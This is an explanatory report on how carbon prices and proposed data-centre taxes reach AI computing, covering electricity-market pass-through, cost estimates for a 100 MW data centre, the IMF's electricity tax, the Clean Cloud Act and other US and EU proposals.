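# Carbon pricing for AI and computing, including border charges on imports

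## How a carbon price reaches a data centre

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a business or household emits. Economists defend it as a way of charging for damage that falls on other people. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for fuel and staff, but the warming from its emissions affects everyone, so without a charge the owner has no financial reason to take that harm into account. The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the general remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to tax an activity in line with the harm it causes. Polluters will then cut back wherever that costs them less than paying the tax.

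Governments price carbon with one of two instruments. A carbon tax fixes the price and lets the quantity of emissions adjust. Under an emissions trading system (ETS), the government caps total emissions, issues a matching number of allowances (each a permit to emit one tonne) and requires every emitter to hand over one for each tonne it emits. Firms buy allowances at auction or from each other, and the market sets the price. Some industries also receive free allowances, known as free allocation, usually to stop production moving abroad. The European Union has run an ETS since 2005. *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (Silva, 2026) reported that its auctions raised 43.2 billion euros in 2025, 11% more than the year before.

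A carbon price that applies only at home can cause carbon leakage, which is a rise in emissions elsewhere because a climate policy's costs moved production or investment there. The usual response is a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the domestic carbon price, sometimes paired with a rebate on exports. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), covers electricity and listed goods such as steel and cement. As of December 2026, it does not cover cloud or AI services.

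Data centres emit little carbon dioxide on site. Most have diesel generators for power cuts, but in countries with reliable grids operators mainly run them for tests lasting half an hour to an hour every four to six weeks, according to experts interviewed for *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency. Most of the emissions come from the power stations that supply the electricity, and those stations pay the carbon price. Apart from some levies aimed at data centres themselves, a carbon price therefore reaches computing through the electricity bill.

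### Electricity use and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, publishes the standard figures on data centres' electricity use. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The agency expected them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by only 70%, emissions per megawatt-hour that data centres buy must fall by about 15% on average.

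Data centres' emissions are still modest. In its first detailed study, in April 2025, the IEA put them at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and projected 300 million by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The agency has since raised the 2035 figure to about 350 million tonnes, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's power sector. According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*, data centres produced 0.5% of all carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, and the IEA projected in 2025 that their share would reach 1% by 2030, or 1.4% if the industry grew faster.

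AI's share of data-centre emissions is harder to estimate. According to the IEA, electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides by the agency's Natalie Kauf (June 2026), shows this growth beside a 40% rise for conventional data centres over the same years. Those rates fit the IEA's totals only if AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of the total, and use more than 500 TWh in 2030. The IEA's full report, also titled *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), projects that AI-focused use will "more than" triple, which would lower the 2025 estimate towards 150 TWh. If that electricity is as carbon-intensive as the data-centre average, AI accounts for 65 to 75 million tonnes of emissions a year. This estimate is calculated from the IEA's numbers and is not one the agency has published.

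An older estimate, which Schmid and colleagues finished in December 2024, was far lower. It put AI's emissions in the twenty highest-emitting countries at about 17 million tonnes for 2024 and projected a sevenfold rise to 118 million by 2028. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the IEA counts whole facilities built around AI chips. Another reason is that hardly anyone outside the companies knows the real figures. The IEA asks the industry for more systematic disclosure, with good reason. By its account, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while video generation and agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Small errors about what people use AI for can therefore cause large errors in estimates of electricity use.

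### From the allowance to the bill

Wholesale electricity markets in Europe and much of the United States rank power stations from cheapest to most expensive, in what is called the merit order. Each station bids the price at which it will run. The market operator accepts bids from the lowest up until supply meets demand, and the last bid it accepts sets the price that every buyer pays and every accepted station receives.

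A made-up example shows how a carbon price changes this. Suppose customers want 500 megawatts (MW). The market has 300 MW of wind and nuclear plants that cost almost nothing to run, 300 MW of coal plants that cost 50 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), and 300 MW of gas plants that cost 60 euros. Coal emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and gas emits 0.4. With no carbon price, the operator takes all the wind and nuclear power and 200 MW of coal. Coal sets the price, so customers pay 50 euros per MWh for all their power.

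Now the government requires an allowance for each tonne emitted, and allowances trade at 80 euros. The coal plant needs 0.9 of an allowance per MWh, which adds 72 euros and raises its bid to 122 euros. The gas plant's bid rises by 32 euros, to 92 euros. Gas is now cheaper than coal, so the operator takes 200 MW of gas instead, and the price for everyone becomes 92 euros. Emissions fall from 180 tonnes an hour to 80.

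The size of the bid does not depend on whether the station paid for its allowances. A plant holding free ones could sell them for 80 euros apiece if it stayed idle, so running still costs it 80 euros a tonne in lost sales, and a profit-seeking owner will bid accordingly. (This holds when the number of free allowances is fixed in advance. China does it differently, and the difference matters below.)

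Buyers in the example pay an extra 42 euros per MWh on 500 MWh, or 21,000 euros an hour. The gas plants spend 6,400 euros of that on allowances and 2,000 on the extra running cost of gas over coal. The other 12,600 euros goes to the owners of the wind and nuclear plants, whose costs have not changed. This is how a carbon price rewards people for building clean power stations, though it is easy to see it as a flaw.

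A data centre in this market pays the 92 euros, either directly or through a supplier, plus grid fees and taxes. Many operators sign long contracts with wind and solar farms at an agreed price, and Kauf notes that the technology sector is the largest corporate buyer of such contracts. Until it expires, such a contract can protect the operator from a rise in the carbon price. It offers less protection at renewal, because the farm's owner knows what the power would sell for on the open market.

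### Why a clean grid can still be expensive

Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of electricity. In the example, the average is 0.16 tonnes per MWh (80 tonnes spread over 500 MWh), but the intensity of the gas plant that sets the price is 0.4. Multiplying the average by the allowance price gives an expected increase in the power price of about 13 euros per MWh. The price rose by 42 euros, mostly because the gas plant's allowance costs raised the price of all the power, and partly because gas was already the more expensive fuel.

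Computer scientists who try to schedule computing for clean hours draw a closely related distinction. In *CATS*, Chen and Zong (2026) contrast the average emissions rate with the marginal rate, which is the extra emissions when demand rises a little. The two differ because only some plants turn up or down in response to demand. Chen and Zong used marginal estimates from the data provider WattTime for 2022 to 2024. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and averages a few tens of grams per kilowatt-hour, but its marginal rate was 847 pounds per MWh, or about 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of a gas plant. Sweden runs on hydropower, nuclear and wind, yet its marginal rate was about 787 grams, slightly above Germany's 775.

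European grids trade electricity with each other all day, so using an extra megawatt-hour in Stockholm often means Sweden exports one less, and a fossil-fuelled plant in another country makes up the difference. Trade also links prices, so when the cables between countries have spare capacity, a gas plant abroad can set the price in a country that burns hardly any gas itself.

The marginal rate is only a guide to the price, because it is a model estimate and the plant that responds to extra demand may not be the one that set the price an hour earlier. Transmission limits also affect local prices. When the lines south out of northern Sweden are full, local hydropower and wind set the price there, and electricity is cheap whatever the country's marginal rate. Even so, choosing a low-carbon grid does not exempt a data centre from the carbon price. A site in France can pay more for carbon than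 one on a much dirtier grid with no carbon price.

### How much of the carbon price gets through

Pass-through is the share of a carbon cost that a seller recovers through higher prices. The theory above predicts that, with full pass-through, each extra euro on the allowance price raises the power price in proportion to the emissions per MWh of the plant that sets it. The rise is about 40 cents per MWh if that is an efficient gas plant and around a euro if it is an old coal plant. Schmid and colleagues collected the studies that tested this prediction, and the results are mixed.

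Kosch and colleagues found in 2022 that a rise of one euro per tonne in the EU allowance price lifted power prices by 0.5 to 1 euro per MWh, depending on which plants a country has. This is about what would be expected if power stations recover nearly all of the carbon cost. In California, where gas usually sets the price, Woo and colleagues found an increase of 0.15 to 0.59 dollars per MWh for each extra dollar. The lower end of that range implies that some of the cost was not passed on. In New Zealand, Apergis found that increases in the carbon price were passed on in full over the long run. For Spain, Freitas and Silva reported that a 1% change in the carbon price moved electricity prices by 0.24%, which can be compared with the other figures only once the price levels are known. If carbon is at 10 euros per tonne and power at 50 euros per MWh, the Spanish estimate equals 1.20 euros per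 MWh for each euro per tonne. If both are at 80 euros, it equals 0.24 euros per MWh.

Other researchers found that carbon prices had little effect on electricity prices, or a negative one. Cotton and Mello found minimal impact from Australia's short-lived scheme, and Palmer and colleagues found little effect from rising prices in regional American carbon markets. Jouvet and Solier found positive effects in some European markets and negative ones in others, especially Italy. Wolff and Feuerriegel found a negative effect in the EU's intraday market, where traders make last-minute adjustments.

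These findings do not deserve equal weight. A negative effect is hard to reconcile with how power stations bid, and it is more likely that the carbon price's effect was too small to detect. For much of the 2010s an EU allowance cost less than 10 euros, while gas prices, coal prices, wind and demand all moved the electricity price by much more. The American result has a different plausible cause. Power stations in states with a carbon price share a grid with stations in states without one, and if a station without a carbon price sets the electricity price, that price does not include the allowance cost. At today's EU carbon prices, the 0.5 to 1 euro range is the better guide for Europe, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a market with a different design.

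Generators may also pass on increases in carbon costs but not decreases, according to most of the studies in the German review that looked at the question. If so, a data centre gains less from a fall in the allowance price than it loses from a rise.

The effect should weaken over time, because a carbon price changes which power plants exist. Each new wind or solar farm adds hours in which no fossil plant sets the price. Pietzcker and colleagues modelled a much tighter EU cap, with allowances falling 63% by 2030 instead of 43%, and found that the total cost of the EU power system from 2018 to 2052 rose by only 5%, from 3,500 to 3,680 billion euros. In the meantime, grid fees and taxes, which the allowance price does not directly affect, make up a good part of most customers' bills.

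### A 100 MW data centre

A large data centre might draw 100 MW around the clock, or 876,000 MWh a year. If the power stations supplying it emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, their emissions come to about 350,000 tonnes a year. At 80 euros a tonne, the carbon cost is about 28 million euros a year, or 32 euros per MWh.

The 80 euros is a round number for illustration, and the market price moves daily. Each one-euro change in the allowance price changes this data centre's annual cost by about 350,000 euros. During 2025 allowances traded between roughly 60 and 90 euros, which would put the annual cost at 21 to 32 million euros. For September 2026, CRU Group's *Stable prices as upward trend offsets strong wind forecasts* (2026) had carbon prices holding steady, as plentiful wind and recovering nuclear output, which both reduce the need for allowances, offset a longer upward trend. Politics also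 affects the price. In November the EU was weakening a planned reform of its carbon market, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Forecasters whose models Schmid and colleagues cite mostly expected the earlier tightening of the cap to raise the allowance price to between 120 and 160 euros, at which the same data centre would pay 42 to 56 million euros a year.

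The 0.4 is the less certain input because it has to describe the emissions rate of the plant that sets the price, not the grid's average. With the pass-through range from Kosch and colleagues, an 80-euro allowance adds 40 to 80 euros per MWh, and the annual cost becomes 35 to 70 million euros. The two rates differ widely in France. At an average of 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, the data centre's share of French emissions is about 26,000 tonnes, worth 2 million euros at 80 euros a tonne. If plants at France's marginal rate set the price in every hour, the data centre would pay 27 million euros. They do not, so the true figure lies between the two, and an operator who budgeted from the French average would underestimate the cost.

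The 28 million euros is small compared with the cost of building a data centre. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt, or 4 to 5 billion dollars for 100 MW. Carbon costs are larger relative to the power bill. Schmid and colleagues estimated that the rise in EU allowance prices between 2018 and 2021 added about 220 million euros to what German data centres spent on electricity in 2022, or 11% of a bill of about 2 billion. They call this an upper bound because allowance prices climbed steeply in those years and Germany burns a lot of coal and gas.

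### Where computing pays a carbon price

This applies only where power stations face a carbon price, and most of the world's computing is in places where that price is low or absent. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data-centre electricity use, according to TRT World's *AI-driven data centres to double power use by 2030, IEA says*. Schmid and colleagues estimate that the United States and China alone account for more than 60%. They found strict pricing of power-sector emissions in 2021 almost only in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Their measure, which comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds up fuel taxes, carbon taxes and allowance prices.

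China has a national emissions trading system, which power stations were the first to join, in 2021. But they get most of their allowances free, and they get more as they generate more electricity. Suppose the government grants 0.8 allowances per MWh and a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh. The plant is then short of allowances for only 0.1 tonnes per MWh. Even at EU prices that would add 8 euros per MWh to its costs, compared with 72 under the European rules, and Chinese allowances have traded far below European ones. The scheme gives owners of inefficient coal plants a reason to improve them, but gives data centre operators almost no reason to use less coal power. According to Kitson, the IEA expects coal to supply nearly half the power for China's AI data centres.

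The United States has no national carbon price. California and Washington State run their own markets, which cover electricity along with much else, and a group of north-eastern states runs the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power stations only. Most of the building is going on elsewhere. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, compiled data-centre capacity for eleven hubs around the world, none of them in China. The American and European ones line up against carbon prices like this:

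| Hub | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Carbon price on power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | In the north-eastern market from 2021 to 2023; return contested since |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | None |
| Atlanta | 1,800 | 10,000 | None |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | UK ETS |
| Dublin | 1,260 | 695 | EU ETS |
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | EU ETS |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | EU ETS |

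The three American hubs hold 65% of the operating capacity across all eleven hubs and 88% of the planned capacity. The three EU hubs hold 13% of operating capacity and 3% of planned capacity. Many of the planned projects will never open, but the gap is far too wide for cancellations to close.

Virginia matters most, and its position is the least settled. Membership of the north-eastern carbon market would raise power prices there less than the same carbon price does in Europe. Virginia buys its power on a grid that serves thirteen states, most of them without a carbon price, so a plant in Ohio or West Virginia can set the power price for a data centre outside Washington. Chen and Zong put the marginal emissions rate in that part of the grid at about 1,250 pounds per MWh, or 567 grams per kilowatt-hour, two-thirds above northern California's. At 80 euros a tonne, emissions at that rate would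 cost a 100 MW data centre about 40 million euros a year.

Two of the best-known AI sites, the Stargate campus in Abilene and xAI's in Memphis, are in Texas and Tennessee, which do not price carbon from power generation. Developers short of grid connections are building their own gas-fired plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Under EU rules, the owner of a large gas plant like these would need allowances to cover its emissions, whereas in most American states the owner pays no carbon price.

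## Charges aimed at data centres themselves

Congress shows little sign of pricing carbon across the whole economy, so some lawmakers and economists would charge data centres directly. Their proposals are often grouped together as data-centre taxes, and only those that would charge for emissions are carbon prices; the others would charge for electricity, revenue or new buildings.

### One sector or the whole economy

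The case for pricing all emissions is that it reduces them at the lowest cost. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre's power supply, a cement kiln or a car, so the cheapest cuts should come first. If only data centres face a charge of 80 dollars a tonne, an operator will spend 75 dollars to avoid a tonne while a steelworks that pays no charge passes up a cut that would cost 10. In *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress*, a comparison for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, Windorf and Ye (2026) call an economy-wide price the most efficient way to reduce emissions and treat single-sector charges as a substitute in its absence.

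Data centres also account for a small share of emissions. PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026) reported an estimate of 28.3 million tons of carbon dioxide from those sites' electricity. The United States emits nearly 5 billion tonnes a year, so a charge on those sites alone would cover less than 1% of the country's emissions. At 80 dollars a ton, it would raise at most 2.3 billion dollars a year.

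The main argument for charging one sector is that the alternative is no carbon price at all. Two of the broader bills that Windorf and Ye compare would tax carbon across the economy from 2027, starting at 40 and 75 dollars a tonne, and another would set up a national ETS with a minimum auction price of 15 dollars. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives average American grid emissions of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, with full pass-through, those prices would add about 15, 28 and 6 dollars per MWh to the cost of power. None of the bills had clear momentum in February 2026, and data centres are already being built. A charge can influence where a developer builds and what powers the site far more easily before construction than after.

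That is a reasonable argument for a stopgap, but it weakens once power stations pay a general carbon price.

### What each kind of charge rewards

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from a policy institute at Vanderbilt University, lists taxes on data centres' emissions, electricity and gross receipts. It lists taxes on computer equipment and on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, separately. The distinctions matter because operators respond to whatever the tax is based on.

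| Charge on | Ways for an operator to pay less | What it does not reward |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from electricity | Buy cleaner power, use less of it | Steady demand on the grid |
| Electricity | Improve chips and cooling, compute less | Cleaner power |
| Reserved grid capacity | Reserve only what the site needs, keep demand steady | Cleaner power |
| Computing time or tokens | Run fewer or shorter jobs | Less energy per job, cleaner power |
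| Construction and equipment | Build less, later or elsewhere | Running existing sites better |
| Revenue | Sell less, or sell from outside the tax's reach | Lower energy use or emissions |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper by Faivre and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University, compares several of these bases. They argue that a tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier and more predictable demand. They also point out that electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Steady, predictable demand matters to a utility that has to build power lines for a customer who may never use them. Ohio regulators dealt with that risk without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

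Token counts are a poor proxy for emissions. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so a token tax that matched the damage this year could be ten times too high next year. It would also charge the same amount per token for a small model as for a very large one, which uses much more electricity. A tax on computing time has the same weakness, since an hour on one chip can use several times as much electricity as an hour on another.

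Any tax that applies only to AI needs a definition of AI use. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results counts, given that searches produce data that companies later use to train models. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia faced the same problem in July 2026 with a bill to withdraw a tax break from data centres that devote at least 20% of their use to AI. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) object that Warner does not explain how to measure the 20%. Their employer, the Tax Foundation, generally opposes such taxes, but the complaint is fair, because chips, electricity and floor space would each give a different percentage and the mix of computing jobs changes by the hour.

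A charge on emissions or electricity can cover every data centre, whatever it runs, which avoids having to separate AI from other computing. A kilowatt-hour used to stream a film does as much damage as one used to run a chatbot. But banks and hospitals with their own server halls also pay, unless lawmakers exempt small sites.

### The IMF's electricity tax

The best-known rate for an electricity tax on data centres is 0.032 dollars per kilowatt-hour, from the International Monetary Fund's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024). The rate rises to 0.052 dollars if the tax also covers the harm that air pollution does to local people's health. The tax could raise as much as 18 billion dollars a year worldwide.

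The article gives no workings for data centres, but Hebous and Vernon (2023) set out the method in *Cryptocarbon*, an earlier IMF paper on cryptocurrency mining. They took the carbon price that climate models associate with keeping warming to 2°C, about 75 dollars a tonne, and multiplied it by the average carbon intensity of the countries where miners operate, weighted by each country's share of mining. This gave 0.045 dollars per kilowatt-hour, which implies an intensity of 600 grams per kilowatt-hour. The 2024 article uses 0.047 dollars for crypto, so at the same intensity its carbon price was probably 78 dollars. At that price, the 0.032 dollar figure for data centres implies about 410 grams per kilowatt-hour. The IMF says the figure is lower because data centres tend to be in places with greener electricity.

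The revenue estimate of 18 billion dollars is harder to trace. It would require taxing about 560 TWh of electricity at the lower rate or about 350 TWh at the higher one. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, which would yield 16 billion dollars at the lower rate or 25 billion at the higher one.

Hebous and Vernon expected their tax to cut emissions from crypto mining by around 45%, but electricity makes up much of a miner's costs. A 100 MW data centre would pay 28 million dollars a year at the IMF's lower rate, which is too little compared with its construction cost to make an AI company compute much less. Most of the emissions cuts would have to come from cleaner power, which a flat tax on electricity does not encourage.

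The IMF's flat tax would cost a data centre on a coal-heavy grid, with emissions of 0.9 tonnes per MWh, the same 32 dollars per MWh as one on hydropower, with emissions of 0.02 tonnes. A carbon price of 78 dollars a tonne would cost the first about 70 dollars per MWh and the second less than 2. If the first operator paid for a new wind farm to supply all its power, its bill under the flat tax would not change.

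The IMF's remedy is to combine the tax with credits for contracts with zero-emission power stations, and potentially for renewable energy certificates, which are tradable proof that a clean plant generated a set amount of power. If the credit covers the whole tax, switching to clean power saves $32 per MWh. But a data centre could claim the credit by contracting with a dam running since the 1950s. The dam's previous customers would then draw more from coal and gas plants, and total emissions would stay the same. This is resource shuffling, in which companies reassign existing clean supply on paper to whoever needs it. The credit reduces emissions only if the rules restrict it to clean power that would not otherwise exist.

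A uniform rate also charges some operators twice. A data centre in Frankfurt already pays for carbon in its electricity price, while one in Dallas does not. Where an ETS caps total emissions, the extra tax may achieve little for the climate, because when a data centre saves electricity, other emitters use the allowances this frees up unless the government cancels them. The IMF proposed its tax for a world without a global carbon price, and a country with its own carbon price should deduct that price from the tax. Windorf and Ye describe a precedent in the bill with the 40-dollar tax, which would credit companies for carbon payments to states, in full at first and then less each year. A deduction would be harder to work out for data centres, because their electricity bills don't show the carbon price separately.

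A later IMF study, *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), simulated AI's growth to 2030 and found that American electricity prices could rise by 8.6% if renewables and power lines expand slowly. Under current policies, US emissions would rise by 5.5% and the world's by 1.2%. Another IMF study that month called the social cost of AI's extra emissions minor beside the expected economic gains. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) noted that the study priced the damage at only 39 dollars a ton, which many economists consider too low. The 2024 tax was based on 78 dollars a ton, so using the lower price would halve its rate to 0.016 dollars per kilowatt-hour. The lower price is an estimate of harm, while the higher one is what it takes to meet a temperature target. At either price, the small size of the harm relative to the gains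 is no reason to leave it untaxed, because it means that the industry can afford the tax.

### The Clean Cloud Act

The most detailed American plan for a carbon charge on data centres is the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, a bill that the Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in April 2025. Whitehouse called it "a marker for where this industry needs to be", according to Axios' *Whitehouse sets a marker on data center power spike* (2025). The bill would cover data centres and crypto mines with more than 100 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a thousandth of the size of the 100 MW facility used as an example here.

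Under the bill, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would calculate the carbon intensity of each region's grid and use it as that region's standard for 2026. From 2027 the standard would fall each year by 11% of its 2026 level, reaching 12% of that level in 2034 and zero in 2035. The agency would charge $20 for each tonne above the standard in 2026, and the rate would rise every year by inflation plus $10.

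The annual fee is the electricity used, multiplied by the gap between its carbon intensity and the standard, and then by the rate. The table applies this to two 100 MW facilities that each use 876,000 MWh a year, in a region that starts at the national average of 0.369 tonnes per MWh. One buys grid power at that average, and the other runs its own gas turbines at 0.5 tonnes per MWh. The figures leave out inflation and assume that neither power supply gets cleaner.

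| Year | Standard (tonnes per MWh) | Rate (dollars per tonne) | Fee on grid power (million dollars) | Fee on gas turbines (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.369 | 20 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2027 | 0.328 | 30 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 0.207 | 60 | 8.5 | 15.4 |
| 2034 | 0.044 | 100 | 28.4 | 39.9 |
| 2035 | 0 | 110 | 35.6 | 48.2 |

By 2035 the fee becomes an ordinary carbon tax on all the emissions from a data centre's electricity, but it is much lower before then. In 2027 the facility on grid power pays only about 1.20 dollars per MWh, so it has little reason to use less electricity. It has more reason to buy clean power, because it would owe nothing if 11% of its supply came from zero-carbon sources. Each clean MWh up to that share is therefore worth 11 dollars. Buying more would earn nothing that year, because the bill does not pay facilities for beating the standard.

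A drawback of basing the standard on each region's own grid is that a developer that bought average power would pay nothing in 2026, whether it built in a coal-heavy region or a clean one. The charges would diverge only as the standards fall. In 2030, a data centre would pay 18 dollars per MWh on a grid at 0.7 tonnes per MWh and less than 3 dollars on one at 0.1. The bill also uses the average mix of the utility that serves the site, so a data centre in a clean region would pay little even when its extra demand causes a gas plant to run.

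Utilities would pay the fee on grid power and could recover it only from data centres and crypto mines. A utility that passed it on to other customers would owe a fine of twice the amount. Facilities would pay the fee directly on power from their own plants. *The Clean Cloud Act*, the sponsors' summary from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, explains that charging utilities gives them a reason to invest in clean generation. The bill sets aside 70% of the revenue for long-duration storage and for zero-carbon plants that can run most of the year, and 25% for programmes that lower household power costs.

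The rules on clean-power contracts are the best part of the design because they deal directly with resource shuffling. A contract counts only if the plant started up no more than three years before the data centre, or if it meets one of a few alternatives, such as that the plant would otherwise have closed or had to waste the power. Contracts signed before the law took effect also qualify. The plant must be in the same region as the data centre, or the owner must show that its power physically reaches the data centre. From 2028 the plant must also generate in the same hour as the data centre uses the power, or charge a battery that serves it, so an operator could no longer count solar power generated at noon towards its midnight electricity use without a battery.

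Congress Docket's tracking page, *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, showed no Senate action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced. A House version of the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* went to committee in November 2025. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill's deadline for the EPA to publish the first standards passed a year ago.

Congress has put more effort into deciding who pays for the grid. The House passed a bill in 2026 to protect other customers from data centres' energy costs, but a Democratic senator blocked it because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, reported on a bipartisan bill in November that would make AI companies cover their own grid costs.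 A data centre can pay all of its grid costs and still run on coal without paying for the carbon it emits.

### Yglesias's case for a data-centre carbon tax

The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* (Slow Boring, August 2026) that a carbon tax on data centres might survive politically where a general one has failed. Voters hate carbon pricing, he wrote, but they also hate data centres.

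He would let construction continue. If someone invented a machine that protected every American from cancer but needed 100 TWh of electricity a year, he argues, the country would be right to run it and accept somewhat higher emissions. AI is less impressive than that, but investors are betting that it is valuable, and if they are right, the best level of emissions has risen. However, the benefits and the harm go to different people. Even if Americans shared the gains from AI among themselves, people in hot, poor countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh would suffer much of the extra warming. A tax makes sense because it lets valuable computing go ahead and makes its owners pay for the damage.

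Yglesias would set the rate at the global social cost of carbon, the estimated worldwide harm from one more tonne of emissions. The IMF instead works backwards from a temperature target, an approach he considers misguided. Estimates of the social cost vary widely, so his proposal does not settle the rate. At the 39 dollars a tonne in the IMF's 2025 study, a 100 MW data centre on the average American grid would pay about 13 million dollars a year. At the EPA's 2023 estimate of around 190 dollars, it would pay 61 million. Yglesias would also penalise American companies for using foreign data centres that pay no carbon price.

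His claim that the tax would involve "no consumer-facing price" is too strong, since AI companies would pass some of it on, though most users would hardly notice even a tax of 61 million dollars a year. His political argument is less certain. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. That is encouraging for Yglesias, although the question was not about carbon. The main difficulty, raised in one reader's reply to the essay, is that many opponents of data centres want to ban them or slow them down with regulation, and a tax that lets construction continue may not satisfy them.

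Yglesias also admits that someone would have to decide which emissions belong to which data centre, and thinks a rough answer is good enough. He is probably right for a domestic tax, because the Clean Cloud Act already has a workable rule and the tax authority can check a data centre's electricity meter.

### Taxes on revenue, buildings and electricity

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a data-centre tax plan on 6 August 2026. It would withdraw several tax breaks from new data centres and add an excise on gross receipts (total sales before costs), so it is not a carbon price. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that the excise would apply to facilities that the largest operators own or rent and to those that serve the biggest buyers of computing. For all but the largest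 companies, data-centre assets built before 2024 would be exempt. The plan also covers data centres in orbit. If a company labelled one as foreign to avoid the tax, American customers' payments for using it would face a withholding tax.

A data centre running on hydropower would pay the same excise as one running on coal if their sales were equal. The white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers and communities. The excise suits that purpose, but it shouldn't count as climate policy. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have been choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

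The choice to tax gross receipts has drawn the sharpest criticism. Wyden wants a rate in the low single digits. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on receipts can equal 40% or even 200% of a company's net income, depending on its expenses. The tax would equal 40% for a company that keeps $10 of every $100 in sales, and 200% for one that keeps $2. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same objection. A carbon charge can also exceed profits, but an operator can reduce it by buying cleaner power, whereas the main way to reduce a tax on sales is to sell less.

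Warner's bill would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year unless the building holds a gold or platinum certificate under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise 29.9 billion dollars over ten years, mostly by collecting tax sooner. The bill would give developers a reason to put up a greener building, but no reason to choose cleaner power for the next twenty years beyond whatever energy criteria the certificate includes.

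Virginia has got further than Congress. In June 2026 its lawmakers sent the governor a budget with a "first-in-the-nation" tax on data centres' electricity (Koklanaris, 2026, *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax*). The budget also keeps the industry's exemption from sales tax, which had divided the two chambers. The state Senate had earlier proposed a fee that would raise 1.2 billion dollars in the 2028 fiscal year (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*). If the state's 11,300 MW of data centres ran at full power all year, the fee would come to about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a little over a third of the IMF's basic rate.

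Unless Virginia adds credits for clean power, its tax will have the weakness of any flat electricity tax, which is that it charges clean and dirty power at the same rate. If the state rejoins the north-eastern carbon market, the tax will also be added to that market's carbon price, although the overlap would be small.

### Where data centres already pay directly

In the EU, a data centre needs its own ETS allowances if its on-site combustion units can together take in more than 20 MW of fuel energy. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of that energy into electricity, so about 8 MW of back-up power reaches the threshold. Units that take in less than 3 MW of fuel do not count towards the total, and member states may exempt back-up units that run no more than 300 hours a year.

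The resulting bills are small if the generators run only for tests. On the test schedule that Schmid and colleagues' experts described, a site with 100 MW of diesel generators would run them for 4 to 13 hours a year. Even at full load, that produces less than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which costs under 80,000 euros at 80 euros a tonne. If the site instead had 100 MW of turbines supplying the data centre all year, emitting 0.5 tonnes per MWh, it would need 438,000 allowances a year, worth 35 million euros at the same price.

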